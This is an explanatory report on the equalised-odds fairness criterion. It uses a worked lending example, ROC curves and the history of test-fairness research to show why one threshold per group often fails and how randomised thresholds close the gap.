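# Equalised odds by post-processing: why one score threshold per group is usually not enough, and how randomised thresholds close the gap

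## Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or admit a student. Anyone who bases such decisions on statistical predictions will sometimes reject people who would have done well and sometimes accept people who do badly. Equalised odds requires each of these mistakes to occur at the same rate in every group for which discrimination is a concern, such as each race or sex.

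*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the criterion, named it equalised odds, and gave a method for meeting it. The method keeps the predictive model as it is and changes only the rule that turns its output into decisions, making some decisions at random if necessary.

### Scores and thresholds

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay. It uses a model to turn facts about the applicant, such as income and credit history, into a score, which is a number or grade that is higher when repayment looks more likely. The lender picks a threshold and accepts everyone whose score is above it. Scores need not come from machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats body mass index as a crude score for diabetes risk, with a threshold at 30.

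Statisticians call one of the two possible outcomes "positive". In this report, the positive outcome is the one the decision-maker hopes for, so a positive applicant is one who would repay. According to the textbook chapter, work on loan default often labels the default itself as positive, which swaps the meaning of the two error rates defined below.

This report uses a small invented example throughout. A lender grades applicants as high, medium or low. The applicants come from two groups, A and B, and each group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default.

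| Grade | A: repayers | A: defaulters | B: repayers | B: defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 10 | 75 | 20 | 60 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive outcome, and here it is one half in both groups. Real base rates usually differ, and the textbook chapter notes that even the best possible predictor will then generally have different error rates in different groups. Because the base rates are equal here, any difference in errors between A and B must come from how well the grades sort the people in each group.

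### The true and false positive rates

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the positive outcome whom the decision-maker accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among people with the negative outcome. Suppose the lender accepts only applicants with the high grade. In group A it accepts 70 of the 100 repayers and 10 of the 100 defaulters, which gives a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10. In group B the TPR is 0.50 and the FPR is 0.20. The TPR is a success rate, but it also determines an error rate, because a lender that accepts 70% of repayers wrongly refuses the other 30%.

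The FPR's denominator is all defaulters, including those the lender turned away, so the FPR is not the same as the share of loans that end in default. Under the high-only rule, 20 of group B's 70 loans (29%) end in default, while the group's FPR is 20%.

Lowering the threshold lets more people through, so neither the true positive rate (TPR) nor the false positive rate (FPR) can fall. According to Flach's *ROC Analysis* (2016), the TPR at a given threshold is the proportion of the positives' score distribution above it, and the FPR is the corresponding proportion of the negatives' distribution. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection theory, plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. It runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nobody passes, to (1, 1), where everybody passes.

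The lender's three grades allow four thresholds, and so four points for each group:

| Whom the lender accepts | A: (FPR, TPR) | B: (FPR, TPR) | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 100 | 100 |
| High only | (0.10, 0.70) | (0.20, 0.50) | 40 | 70 |
| Medium or above | (0.25, 0.90) | (0.40, 0.80) | 35 | 60 |
| Everybody | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 100 | 100 |

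A score with hundreds of values traces a nearly smooth curve, while a score with three grades gives only a few points. Graphs usually join these points with straight lines, but no single threshold reaches the positions between them, though choosing between two thresholds at random does.

The curve for a perfect score would reach the top left corner, (0, 1), where the lender accepts every repayer and no defaulter. With a worthless score, the lender would accept repayers and defaulters at equal rates, so the curve would follow the diagonal. The area under the curve measures how far the curve rises from the diagonal towards that corner. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer outscores a randomly chosen defaulter, counting ties as half. With the points joined, the area is about 0.87 in group A and 0.72 in group B.

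Group B's curve runs below group A's everywhere between the endpoints because the grades separate B's repayers from B's defaulters less well. Both groups have the same base rate, so the lower curve does not mean that people in group B default more often. Hardt and colleagues stress the same point about real data. They drew ROC curves by race for a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting as a defaulter anyone who went at least 90 days without paying a debt during the next 18 to 24 months. The scores predicted default more accurately among white borrowers than among black, Hispanic or Asian borrowers.

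### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Write Y for the true outcome (1 if the person would repay, 0 if not), D for the decision (1 for acceptance) and G for the person's group. A decision rule satisfies equalised odds if D and G are independent conditional on Y:

D ⊥ G | Y

In words, once we know whether a person would repay, learning the person's group gives no further information about the decision. When outcome and decision are both yes-or-no, the condition amounts to two equations, which must hold for every pair of groups a and b:

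P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

The first equation makes the TPRs equal and the second makes the FPRs equal. Many authors call the condition "separation", including Ferrara (2026), whose doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents it alongside the other common criteria.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues defined in the same paper, keeps only the first equation. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but defaulters' chances may differ between groups. This weaker requirement typically costs the lender less.

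Neither criterion requires equal acceptance rates. That standard is called demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds partly to address its faults. If 80% of one group would repay and 50% of another, a lender with perfect foresight would accept exactly those people. This would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalised odds, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups. Demographic parity also permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match, which equalised odds rules out. Equalised odds does not guarantee good decisions, however, because a lender that refuses everybody also satisfies it.

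An auditor can check either criterion using only a count of people by group, outcome and decision, without access to the model. But an auditor cannot tell from these counts alone how a disparity arose, and if the recorded outcome is itself a distorted measure of merit, equal error rates with respect to it are worth little. Hardt and colleagues therefore present their criterion as a way of finding problems that need a closer look, and say that satisfying it does not prove a system fair.

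The definition also extends from decisions to scores. A score satisfies equalised odds if its distributions among repayers and among defaulters are each the same in every group. Any common threshold then gives all groups the same FPR and TPR. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) restates this and adds that when the score lacks this property, as is usual, a single threshold generally violates equalised odds.

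### The rule with the fewest errors, and its gap

Suppose the lender considers both errors equally bad and wants to make as few as possible. *Classification* gives the decision-theoretic rule, which is to accept a person when the probability of the positive outcome, here repayment, is above one half. In group A, repayers make up 88% of the high grade (70 of 80), 57% of the medium grade (20 of 35) and 12% of the low grade (10 of 85). In group B the figures are 71%, 60% and 25%. In both groups the medium grade is above one half and the low grade is below it, so the best rule for each is to accept "medium or above".

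The lender makes 35 wrong decisions in group A and 60 in group B, or 95 among 400 applicants. Any other choice of thresholds does worse. Lending only to high-grade applicants gives 110 errors if applied to both groups, 100 if applied only to A, and 105 if applied only to B. No rule based only on grade and group can make fewer than 95 errors, because the lender already makes the correct decision for most applicants in each of the six combinations.

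The example makes the simplifying assumption that costs are equal, so that the number of errors measures how good a rule is. A lender usually loses far more on a default than it earns in interest on a good loan, and the textbook chapter assumes, for illustration, a ratio of six to one. At that ratio, this lender would accept only the high grade in group A and nobody in group B, where even the high grade has only 2.5 repayers for each defaulter.

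Under "medium or above", the TPR is 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B, and the FPR is 0.25 in A and 0.40 in B. A repayer in group B is therefore twice as likely to be refused as one in group A (20% against 10%), and a defaulter in group B is more likely to get a loan. These differences are barely visible in the acceptance rates, which are 57.5% for group A and 60% for group B.

The equalised-odds gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either TPR or FPR. Here the TPRs differ by 0.10 and the FPRs by 0.15, so the gap is 0.15. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) relaxes the equalised-odds criterion to allow a gap of up to a tolerance r. Exact equalised odds is the case r = 0, and the lender's present rule meets the relaxed criterion if r is at least 0.15. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, computes the same gap under the name "equalized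 odds difference".

Some published figures for "odds" mean something different. AIF360, another software toolkit, offers an "average odds difference", which is the mean of the signed differences in FPR and TPR. For the lender, taking B minus A, that is (0.15 − 0.10) / 2, or 0.025. The two differences have opposite signs and mostly cancel. If group B's FPR were 0.35 instead of 0.40, the average would be exactly zero even though both rates still differed by 0.10 between the groups. A value of 0 therefore does not guarantee equality of odds, although the documentation describes it as indicating that.

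### Post-processing

A developer who wants to shrink the gap can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, lists reweighting, resampling and learned representations that hide group membership while keeping information useful for prediction. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a constraint or a penalty on unequal error rates. Post-processing changes only the decisions made from the finished model's scores.

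According to Ferrara, pre-processed data can be used with any learning algorithm, but altering the data may destroy patterns that were legitimately predictive. In-processing can pursue accuracy and fairness together, and Ferrara says it typically balances them best, although Cruz and Hardt's experiments contradict that ranking. It also limits the developer to particular kinds of model and requires control of the training. Post-processing needs no retraining and works on a system that somebody else built, but Ferrara warns that adjusting the outputs often harms the model's quality.

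Post-processing produces a rule that Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor. It may use only the score, the person's group and chance. To build it, the lender needs past cases, or summary counts of them, that link score, group and outcome. To apply it to a new applicant, the lender needs only the score and the group. A common objection to the method is that the rule uses the group at all.

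For the lender in the example, post-processing means keeping the three grades and reconsidering whom to accept at each. Giving each group its own threshold usually cannot equalise both error rates at once, so the 2016 method also draws thresholds at random.

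## Before 2016: separate cut-offs in testing and random mixing of decision rules

Both parts of the 2016 method are older than research on fairness in machine learning. By the early 1970s, specialists in educational and employment testing had proposed giving each group its own threshold, which they called a cut-off. Statisticians working on a different problem had learned to use chance to reach error rates that no single threshold gives.

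### Separate thresholds in the test-fairness debate

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by larger employers and by universities that take federal money, and the tests they used to select people immediately came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the decade of work that followed, in which testing researchers defined several fairness criteria that machine-learning researchers later defined again.

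In the late 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first formal measure of test bias. Under this measure, one line predicts college grades from test scores for all groups, and the test is biased for a group if the line's predictions for that group are consistently too high or too low. Cleary looked at three colleges and found little evidence that the SAT, an American university entrance test, was biased in this way. If groups need different lines, a college using this definition fits one to each group and admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades.

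In *Bias in Selection*, Cole objected that such a rule penalises any group whose grades the test predicts poorly. Even an applicant from that group with an excellent score gets a predicted grade close to the group's average. In one of Cole's hypothetical cases, 15.9% of the minority applicants could have succeeded, but the rule admitted none of them.

In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed instead that each group's acceptance rate be proportional to its success rate. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their acceptance rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80, and the institution may set a different threshold for each group to achieve this. The rule constrains only how many people are accepted, so an accepted person who fails counts towards a group's share as much as one who succeeds.

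In the same year, Richard Darlington rewrote the competing definitions as statements about correlations and proved that Cleary's definition conflicts with Thorndike's unless the test predicts perfectly or group and outcome are uncorrelated. Another of Darlington's definitions required that group be uncorrelated with the score once the outcome is taken into account. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, this is the same as equalised odds for the score itself when all the variables follow a joint normal distribution.

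Cole's own criterion, published in 1973, starts from the applicant who would succeed if selected. Such a person should have the same chance of selection in either group. With t₁ and t₂ for the two groups' thresholds, the requirement is

P(score > t₁ | would succeed, group 1) = P(score > t₂ | would succeed, group 2)

Cole's "equal opportunity model" requires equal true positive rates (TPRs) across groups, and Hutchinson and Mitchell call it identical to the equal opportunity criterion of 2016. To apply it, the institution picks a trial threshold for one group, calculates that group's TPR, and finds the threshold that gives the other group the same TPR. It adjusts the first threshold and repeats these steps until the two thresholds together would admit as many people as there are places.

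Cole worked through an example with 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 places. The same line relates scores to predicted performance in both groups, but the minority's average score is one standard deviation lower. The thresholds below are in standard deviations from the majority's average.

| Rule | Minority threshold | Majority threshold | Minority accepted | Majority accepted |
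|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Acceptances in proportion to success (Thorndike) | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed (Cole) | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Under the last rule, 32% of the people who would succeed get a place, whichever group they belong to. This lowers the share of selected people who succeed, though not by much in Cole's examples, where the two largest drops are from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%. Cole thought the institution should bear this loss because it chose the test and can look for a better one. Hardt and colleagues gave much the same argument for their own criteria in 2016.

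Cole's rule does not constrain the false positive rate. In another of the cases, the groups have equal average scores and equal success rates, but the score predicts less well for the minority. The rule accepts the same share of would-be successes from each group, but a larger share of the minority overall. The extra minority acceptances must therefore all be people who would fail, so the minority's false positive rate is higher.

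In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined many criteria, including one that required equal TPRs and equal true negative rates, with one threshold per group. A true negative rate is one minus the FPR, so this criterion is equalised odds. They did not recommend it, arguing that it could hold only in unusual circumstances because it required the groups to have equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this reasoning is flawed. The lender with perfect foresight is a counterexample, since it meets the requirement whatever the base rates. The usual obstacle is the restriction to a single threshold per group, and Petersen and Novick did not consider anything more flexible.

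Work on quantitative definitions of test fairness mostly stopped after that year. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace such definitions with an explicit weighing of social benefits, and Cole, looking back in 2001, wrote that three decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness. The United States Employment Service did treat groups separately for a while. In 1981 it began ranking applicants within their own ethnic group, but Congress banned such adjustments in 1991.

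### Tossing a coin to hit an exact error rate

Cole's procedure assumes normally distributed scores, which vary continuously, so the institution can choose a threshold that gives any TPR it wants. But the lender with three grades, using one threshold per group, can match the TPRs of A and B only by refusing everybody or accepting everybody.

Statisticians had met this difficulty in hypothesis testing. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, treated a test as a rule that rejects a hypothesis whenever some measure of the data exceeds a threshold, and they judged the rule by its long-run error rates. A test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. The best test holds the rate of the first error at a chosen level and makes the second as rare as possible. In lending, let the hypothesis be "this applicant will default", so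 that granting the loan means rejecting the hypothesis. The rate of the first error is then the FPR, and the chance of rejecting a false hypothesis, called the power of the test, is the TPR.

Neyman and Pearson developed their argument for continuous data and remarked that the discrete case was analogous. The general argument does carry over, but with discrete data, it may be that no threshold gives the chosen error rate. Habiger and Rudra (2026) show this in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* with five tosses of a coin. The hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it lands heads 80% of the time. A test that rejects fairness only after five heads wrongly rejects a fair coin 3.1% of the time. Rejecting after four or five heads raises that to 18.75%, so no threshold gives an error rate of 10%.

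The solution is to reject always after five heads, and after exactly four heads to reject with probability 0.44. A fair coin gives five heads with probability 0.03125 and exactly four with probability 0.15625, so the error rate is

0.03125 + 0.44 × 0.15625 = 0.10

The power of this test is 0.508. Without randomising, a statistician who wanted to keep the false positive rate under 10% would have to require five heads, and would detect the biased coin only 33% of the time.

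*FRCI* (2026), a description of statistical software, gives the general form of such a test: it always rejects above the threshold, rejects with a fixed probability exactly at it, and never rejects below it. This is equivalent to choosing at random between two ordinary tests. Rejecting with probability 0.44 after four heads is the same as using the threshold "four or more" with probability 0.44 and "five" with probability 0.56. Both tests reject after five heads and neither rejects after three or fewer, so the random choice affects the result only after exactly four.

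Many statisticians have regarded randomising a test's decision as a device for proving theorems. Charles Geyer and Glen Meeden proposed in 2005 that scientists report the probability of rejection and skip the random draw. A scientist can publish a probability, but a lender has to say yes or no. Habiger and Rudra show that a test can sometimes use much less randomness. Suppose a test of whether a coin is fair uses five tosses. Exactly four heads can occur in five different sequences, and the order of the tosses has no bearing on whether the coin is fair. The statistician can therefore choose in advance two sequences on which to always reject, one on which to reject with probability 0.2, and two on which to never reject. This gives the same error rate and power as randomising on all five sequences, but leaves only one to chance.

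### Mixing two decision rules

The same device works for any pair of decision rules. Suppose rule 1 has false and true positive rates F₁ and T₁, and rule 2 has F₂ and T₂. For each applicant the lender draws at random, using rule 2 with probability w and rule 1 with probability 1 − w. The draw pays no attention to who the applicant is. A defaulter therefore meets rule 1 with probability 1 − w, and it accepts defaulters at rate F₁; otherwise the defaulter meets rule 2, which accepts them at rate F₂. The same reasoning applies to repayers, so the mixture has

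FPR = (1 − w)F₁ + wF₂

TPR = (1 − w)T₁ + wT₂

Both rates are weighted averages with the same weights, so as w goes from 0 to 1, the point (FPR, TPR) moves in a straight line from rule 1's point to rule 2's. This holds whether or not the two rules tend to accept the same people. To get a chosen false positive rate F between F₁ and F₂, the lender sets w = (F − F₁) / (F₂ − F₁).

Mixing two cut-offs can now match group A's TPR to group B's. In group A, "high only" gives an (FPR, TPR) of (0.10, 0.70) and "medium or above" gives (0.25, 0.90). With w = 0.5, the mixture has an FPR of 0.175 and a TPR of 0.80, which equals group B's TPR under "medium or above". The lender accepts every high-grade applicant in group A, tosses a fair coin for each medium-grade one, and refuses the rest. On average it lends to 70 + 10 = 80 of the 100 repayers and to 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 of the 100 defaulters. Cole's criterion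 now holds exactly, but the lender makes 2.5 more wrong decisions in group A than it would under "medium or above". The equalised-odds gap also grows from 0.15 to 0.225, because the FPR is now 0.175 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

Scott, Niranjan and Prager (1998), in *Realisable Classifiers*, stated the mixing result as a theorem about points on an ROC graph. They noted a parallel with randomised tests that the statistician David Spiegelhalter had pointed out to them. They wanted a good rule available at every FPR because designers of systems such as those for medical diagnosis often do not know how serious each kind of error will be. Their work was unrelated to fairness. A score's ROC curve can have dents, where it rises slowly and then steeply, and randomly mixing the rules on either side of a dent gives a higher TPR for the same FPR.

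The two rules can come from different models. Scott and colleagues built two crude detectors of thyroid disease that each used a single measurement and whose ROC curves crossed. They used one set of patients to predict how mixtures of the two would perform, then tested the mixtures on 1,700 patients they had held back. The results agreed with the predictions.

### The ROC hull, and the points nobody wanted

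The lender can also mix mixtures, which lets it reach every point in the convex hull of its thresholds' points. The convex hull of a set of points is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. For group A, it is a four-sided figure whose corners are the points of the lender's four thresholds. Each edge joins two of these corners, and the lender can reach any point on the edge by mixing the two corresponding rules. A straight line through any point inside the figure meets the boundary in two places, and mixing the rules for those two places reaches the point inside. The lender can therefore reach every point of the ROC hull by drawing at random among its four thresholds. The lowest edge is the diagonal, where the lender mixes "nobody" with "everybody" and ignores the grades.

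In 2001 Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, used the upper boundary of the hull to choose among models. If a fraction p of applicants would repay, the expected cost of a rule per applicant is

p × (1 − TPR) × (cost of refusing a repayer) + (1 − p) × FPR × (cost of accepting a defaulter)

Rules with equal expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is (1 − p) times the cost of accepting a defaulter, divided by p times the cost of refusing a repayer. The best rule is the point where the highest such line touches the hull. With equal costs and half the applicants repaying, the slope is 1. Group A's upper edges have slopes of 7, 1.33 and 0.13, so the line touches the corner between the second and third edges, which is "medium or above". If a default costs six times as much as a refused repayer, the slope is 6 and the best corner is "high only". Looking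 at each grade earlier gave the same two rules.

A straight line always touches the hull at a corner, so a lender that only wants to minimise cost never needs to randomise. Provost and Fawcett needed a weighted coin for other goals, such as maximising TPR while keeping FPR under a fixed limit, or choosing the best set of cases when staff can handle only a limited number. For these goals, the best point may lie partway along an upper edge.

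Nobody had a use for the points below the upper boundary. Suppose the lender uses "medium or above" in group A 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin to accept or refuse. This gives (0.30, 0.82), with more loans to defaulters and fewer to repayers than under "medium or above" alone. Provost and Fawcett proved that, for any performance measure that never falls when the TPR rises and never rises when the FPR rises, some point on the upper boundary does at least as well as any point beneath it. They noted that a constraint could exclude the entire upper boundary and leave only interior points, but thought many realistic constraints would not. They had in mind limits on false alarms or workload, each of which concerns a single population with a single hull. Equalised odds requires two groups with different hulls to share a point, which can lie well inside the hull of the group with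 the higher curve.

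## 2016: why one threshold per group generally fails

Equalised odds requires every group to be at the same point on the ROC graph, because a point there records both error rates. With a single threshold, a group can only be at a point on its own ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues therefore observed that separate thresholds satisfy equalised odds only where the curves of all the groups meet. Write C_A(t) for the pair (FPR, TPR) that threshold t produces in group A, and C_B(t) for group B. The lender needs thresholds t_A and t_B such that

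C_A(t_A) = C_B(t_B)

Refusing everybody and accepting everybody are always solutions. Other solutions may exist, depending on whether the curves are identical, cross, or lie one inside the other.

### Identical and matching curves

Hardt and colleagues call the curves identical if each threshold gives the same point in every group. When they are identical, the score itself satisfies equalised odds, and the lender can use whichever shared threshold costs it least.

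Even when two groups' curves match, reaching the same point on them may require a different threshold for each group. Suppose a credit bureau took 20 points off the score of everyone in group B. The order of applicants within the group would stay the same, so B's curve would not change. A shared threshold would now treat B more harshly, but the lender could correct for this by setting B's threshold 20 points lower.

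Hardt and colleagues give an example in which the shift comes from making the score as accurate as possible. In both groups, a measurement follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for people with the positive outcome and on −1 for the rest. The base rates are 88% in the first group and 12% in the second. Because group membership is evidence about the outcome, the most accurate score adds 1 to the measurement in the first group and subtracts 1 in the second. The rule with the fewest errors accepts everyone whose score is above 0. It gives the first group a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.50, and the second group a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.02.

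Thresholds of +1 for the first group and −1 for the second undo the shift. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16 with no randomness, but the share of wrong decisions rises from 8% to 16% in each group.

### Crossing curves

A standard model from medical testing shows when curves cross. It assumes that scores follow a normal distribution among the positives, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and another among the negatives, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function. A threshold t gives

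FPR = Φ((μ₀ − t)/σ₀) and TPR = Φ((μ₁ − t)/σ₁)

Solving the first equation for t and substituting into the second gives the "binormal" curve, which *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* writes as

TPR = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(FPR)), with a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁

Here a measures how far apart the two averages are, and b compares the spread of the negatives' scores with that of the positives'.

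Since Φ always increases, two such curves meet only where the expressions inside it are equal. For groups with values (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), that happens at

Φ⁻¹(FPR) = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂)

Two different binormal curves therefore cross at most once between their endpoints. If b is the same in both groups and a differs, the curves never cross between their endpoints.

Suppose defaulters' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each of two groups. Repayers' scores have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 in the first group, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in the second. Then (a, b) is (1.5, 1) in the first group and (1, 0.5) in the second, and the formula gives (1 − 1.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1. The curves cross at an FPR of Φ(−1), or about 0.16, and a TPR of Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. The second group's curve is higher to the left of this point, and at an FPR of 0.05 the TPR is 0.44 in the first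 group and 0.57 in the second. The first group's curve is higher to the right, and at an FPR of 0.40 its TPR is 0.89, compared with 0.81 in the second group.

The crossing point satisfies equalised odds, but its position depends only on the scores, not on what the lender's mistakes cost. Suppose each group has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the crossing point is a good compromise, with about 93 wrong decisions across the two groups, compared with 91 if each group has its own best threshold. Now suppose a default costs six times as much as a refused repayer. If a refused repayer costs one unit, the crossing point costs 126 units per group. Lending to nobody costs 100 units per group, and the best separate thresholds cost 83 in the first group and 62 in the second. A lender restricted to one threshold per group would therefore satisfy equalised odds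 at the lowest cost by lending to nobody.

*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) also warns that a crossing could force acceptance rates that are much too low or too high. If curves cross several times, *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) recommends the crossing closest to the top left corner. This is only a rough guide, because the best crossing depends on how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives.

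The same formula gives the point where a binormal curve crosses the diagonal, which is the curve of a worthless score (a = 0, b = 1). They cross at Φ⁻¹(FPR) = a/(1 − b), which is 2 for the second group and corresponds to an FPR of 0.977. Above that FPR, this group's modelled score does slightly worse than chance. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* treats values between −2 and 2 as a sign of a visibly unrealistic curve, so the example is just at the limit.

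Comparing the areas under the curves can hide the fact that they cross. The areas here are 0.86 and 0.81, so a reader might conclude that the score works better for the first group at every threshold. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) explains that differences in opposite directions cancel out when only the areas are compared. The measure it studies, the absolute between-ROC area, adds up the gaps between the curves regardless of which curve is higher. In this example it is about 0.07, while the difference between the two areas is 0.04.

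### Nested curves

When one group's curve is higher than the other's everywhere between the endpoints, single thresholds allow only the two trivial solutions. If the lender matches the groups' FPRs, the group with the higher curve has the higher TPR, and if it matches their TPRs, that group has the lower FPR.

The lender's groups A and B are in this position. Three grades allow four possible thresholds in each group, so there are sixteen pairs. The table gives the equalised-odds gap for each pair.

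| | B: nobody | B: high only | B: medium or above | B: everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: nobody** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| **A: high only** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| **A: medium or above** | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| **A: everybody** | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

The gap is zero only if the lender refuses everybody or accepts everybody, and either policy means 200 wrong decisions. Among the other fourteen pairs of thresholds, the smallest gap is 0.15, for "medium or above" in both groups. The lender already uses this rule because it makes the fewest errors (95), so it can reduce the gap by changing thresholds only if it refuses or accepts everybody.

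Finer grades would not necessarily help. Even if the lender could split its grades so that thresholds reached every point on the straight lines between the current points, A's curve would still be above B's everywhere. To give both groups the same error rates, the lender has to move A off its curve, for example by drawing A's threshold at random.

How often real curves are nested is less clear. In *FROC*, Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024) compared groups using several classifiers and datasets. With a logistic regression that predicted income from American census data, the women's curve was consistently above the men's, by at most 0.08. For most of the classifiers they examined, the curves either did not cross or crossed only where the FPR was at most 0.2 or the TPR at least 0.5. They dismissed those crossings because, they argued, practitioners rarely work in these regions. But the regions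 are large and contain both of the lender's useful thresholds in each group, so crossings there could matter a good deal.

### Counting the equations

With more groups, a shared point becomes harder to find. The lender chooses one threshold for each of k groups. Equalised odds requires both the TPR and the FPR to be equal across all groups, which gives 2(k − 1) equations. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs, which gives k − 1. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, likewise classify equalised odds as a pair of linear constraints and equal opportunity as one.

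| Groups | Thresholds to choose | Equations for equalised odds | Equations for equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 7 |

With two groups, there are as many equations as thresholds, so in general the lender has at most a few isolated solutions. With three or more groups, there are more equations than thresholds, and any solution beyond the two trivial ones requires a coincidence. This count is only a guide. If the groups' curves match, many of the equations are redundant and the lender has a whole curve of solutions. If the curves are nested, there is no useful solution even with two groups.

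If a third group is added to the crossing example, its curve passes through the point where the first two cross, (0.16, 0.69), only if its a − b is exactly 0.5, which would be a coincidence. If the third group has a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, then a − b is 0.4, and its curve crosses the first group's at (0.07, 0.50) and the second group's at (0.25, 0.75). Any two of the groups can then satisfy equalised odds with single thresholds, but all three together cannot, except trivially.

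Small and colleagues call it "highly unlikely" that more than two curves share a point. They studied the 2003 credit scores, which cover four racial groups, and chose the most accurate threshold for each group. These thresholds violated equalised odds by 0.28 on their measure, where zero means no violation. Other thresholds might violate it less, since they chose these for accuracy, but Hardt and colleagues had already found that no set of thresholds, one per group, could achieve equalised odds on these data.

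If the lender also considers combinations of characteristics, such as race with sex, the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, as Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*. Three yes-or-no characteristics produce eight groups, so eight thresholds must satisfy fourteen equations.

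Under exact equalised odds, an optimal rule cannot always use a single threshold per group, even on the true probability of the positive outcome. When the curves are nested, such a rule can only accept everybody or nobody, and a lender can usually do better by mixing thresholds, as Jiang and Dobriban's own method allows. For this reason, an earlier result they cite, that such a rule can be optimal for a broad family of fairness constraints, cannot hold for exact equalised odds in general.

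### Why equal opportunity is easier

Under equal opportunity, the lender has one more threshold than it has equations to satisfy. If the curves are continuous, every group can reach every TPR, so the lender can pick a target TPR and find the threshold that meets it in each group. In the two groups with crossing curves, a TPR of 0.80 requires a threshold of 0.66 in the first and 0.32 in the second. The FPRs are then 0.26 and 0.38, which equal opportunity allows.

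In the lending illustration in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, the two groups' curves do not intersect, so separate thresholds cannot achieve equalised odds. They can still achieve equal opportunity. A threshold of 60% for the advantaged group gives a TPR of about 63%, and a different threshold gives the disadvantaged group the same rate.

The lender is still free to choose the target with the lowest cost. According to Hardt and colleagues, the cost of the best rule is a convex function of the TPR (its graph curves upwards like a bowl), so a simple search will find the minimum. The lender compares the costs at two trial TPRs, discards the part of the range beyond the one with the higher cost, and repeats.

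A single threshold per group can reach any chosen TPR only if the score is continuous, so the lender with three grades had to toss a coin to match the TPRs of A and B.

### Why the curves differ

A difference in base rates alone does not separate the groups' ROC curves, so it does not explain why single thresholds fail. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that a group's ROC curve stays the same when its base rate changes but the distribution of features given the outcome does not. The TPR is calculated only from positives and the FPR only from negatives, so the ratio of positives to negatives affects neither.

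Suppose group B had 50 repayers instead of 100, with 25 graded high, 15 medium and 10 low, and the same 100 defaulters as before. Its base rate would fall from one half to one third. Lending to "high only" would still accept half the repayers and a fifth of the defaulters, and the rest of the curve would also stay the same. But the lender's preferred threshold would change. The medium grade would now contain 15 repayers and 20 defaulters, so the rule with the fewest errors would be "high only" in group B and still "medium or above" in group A. The gap would grow from 0.15 to 0.40.

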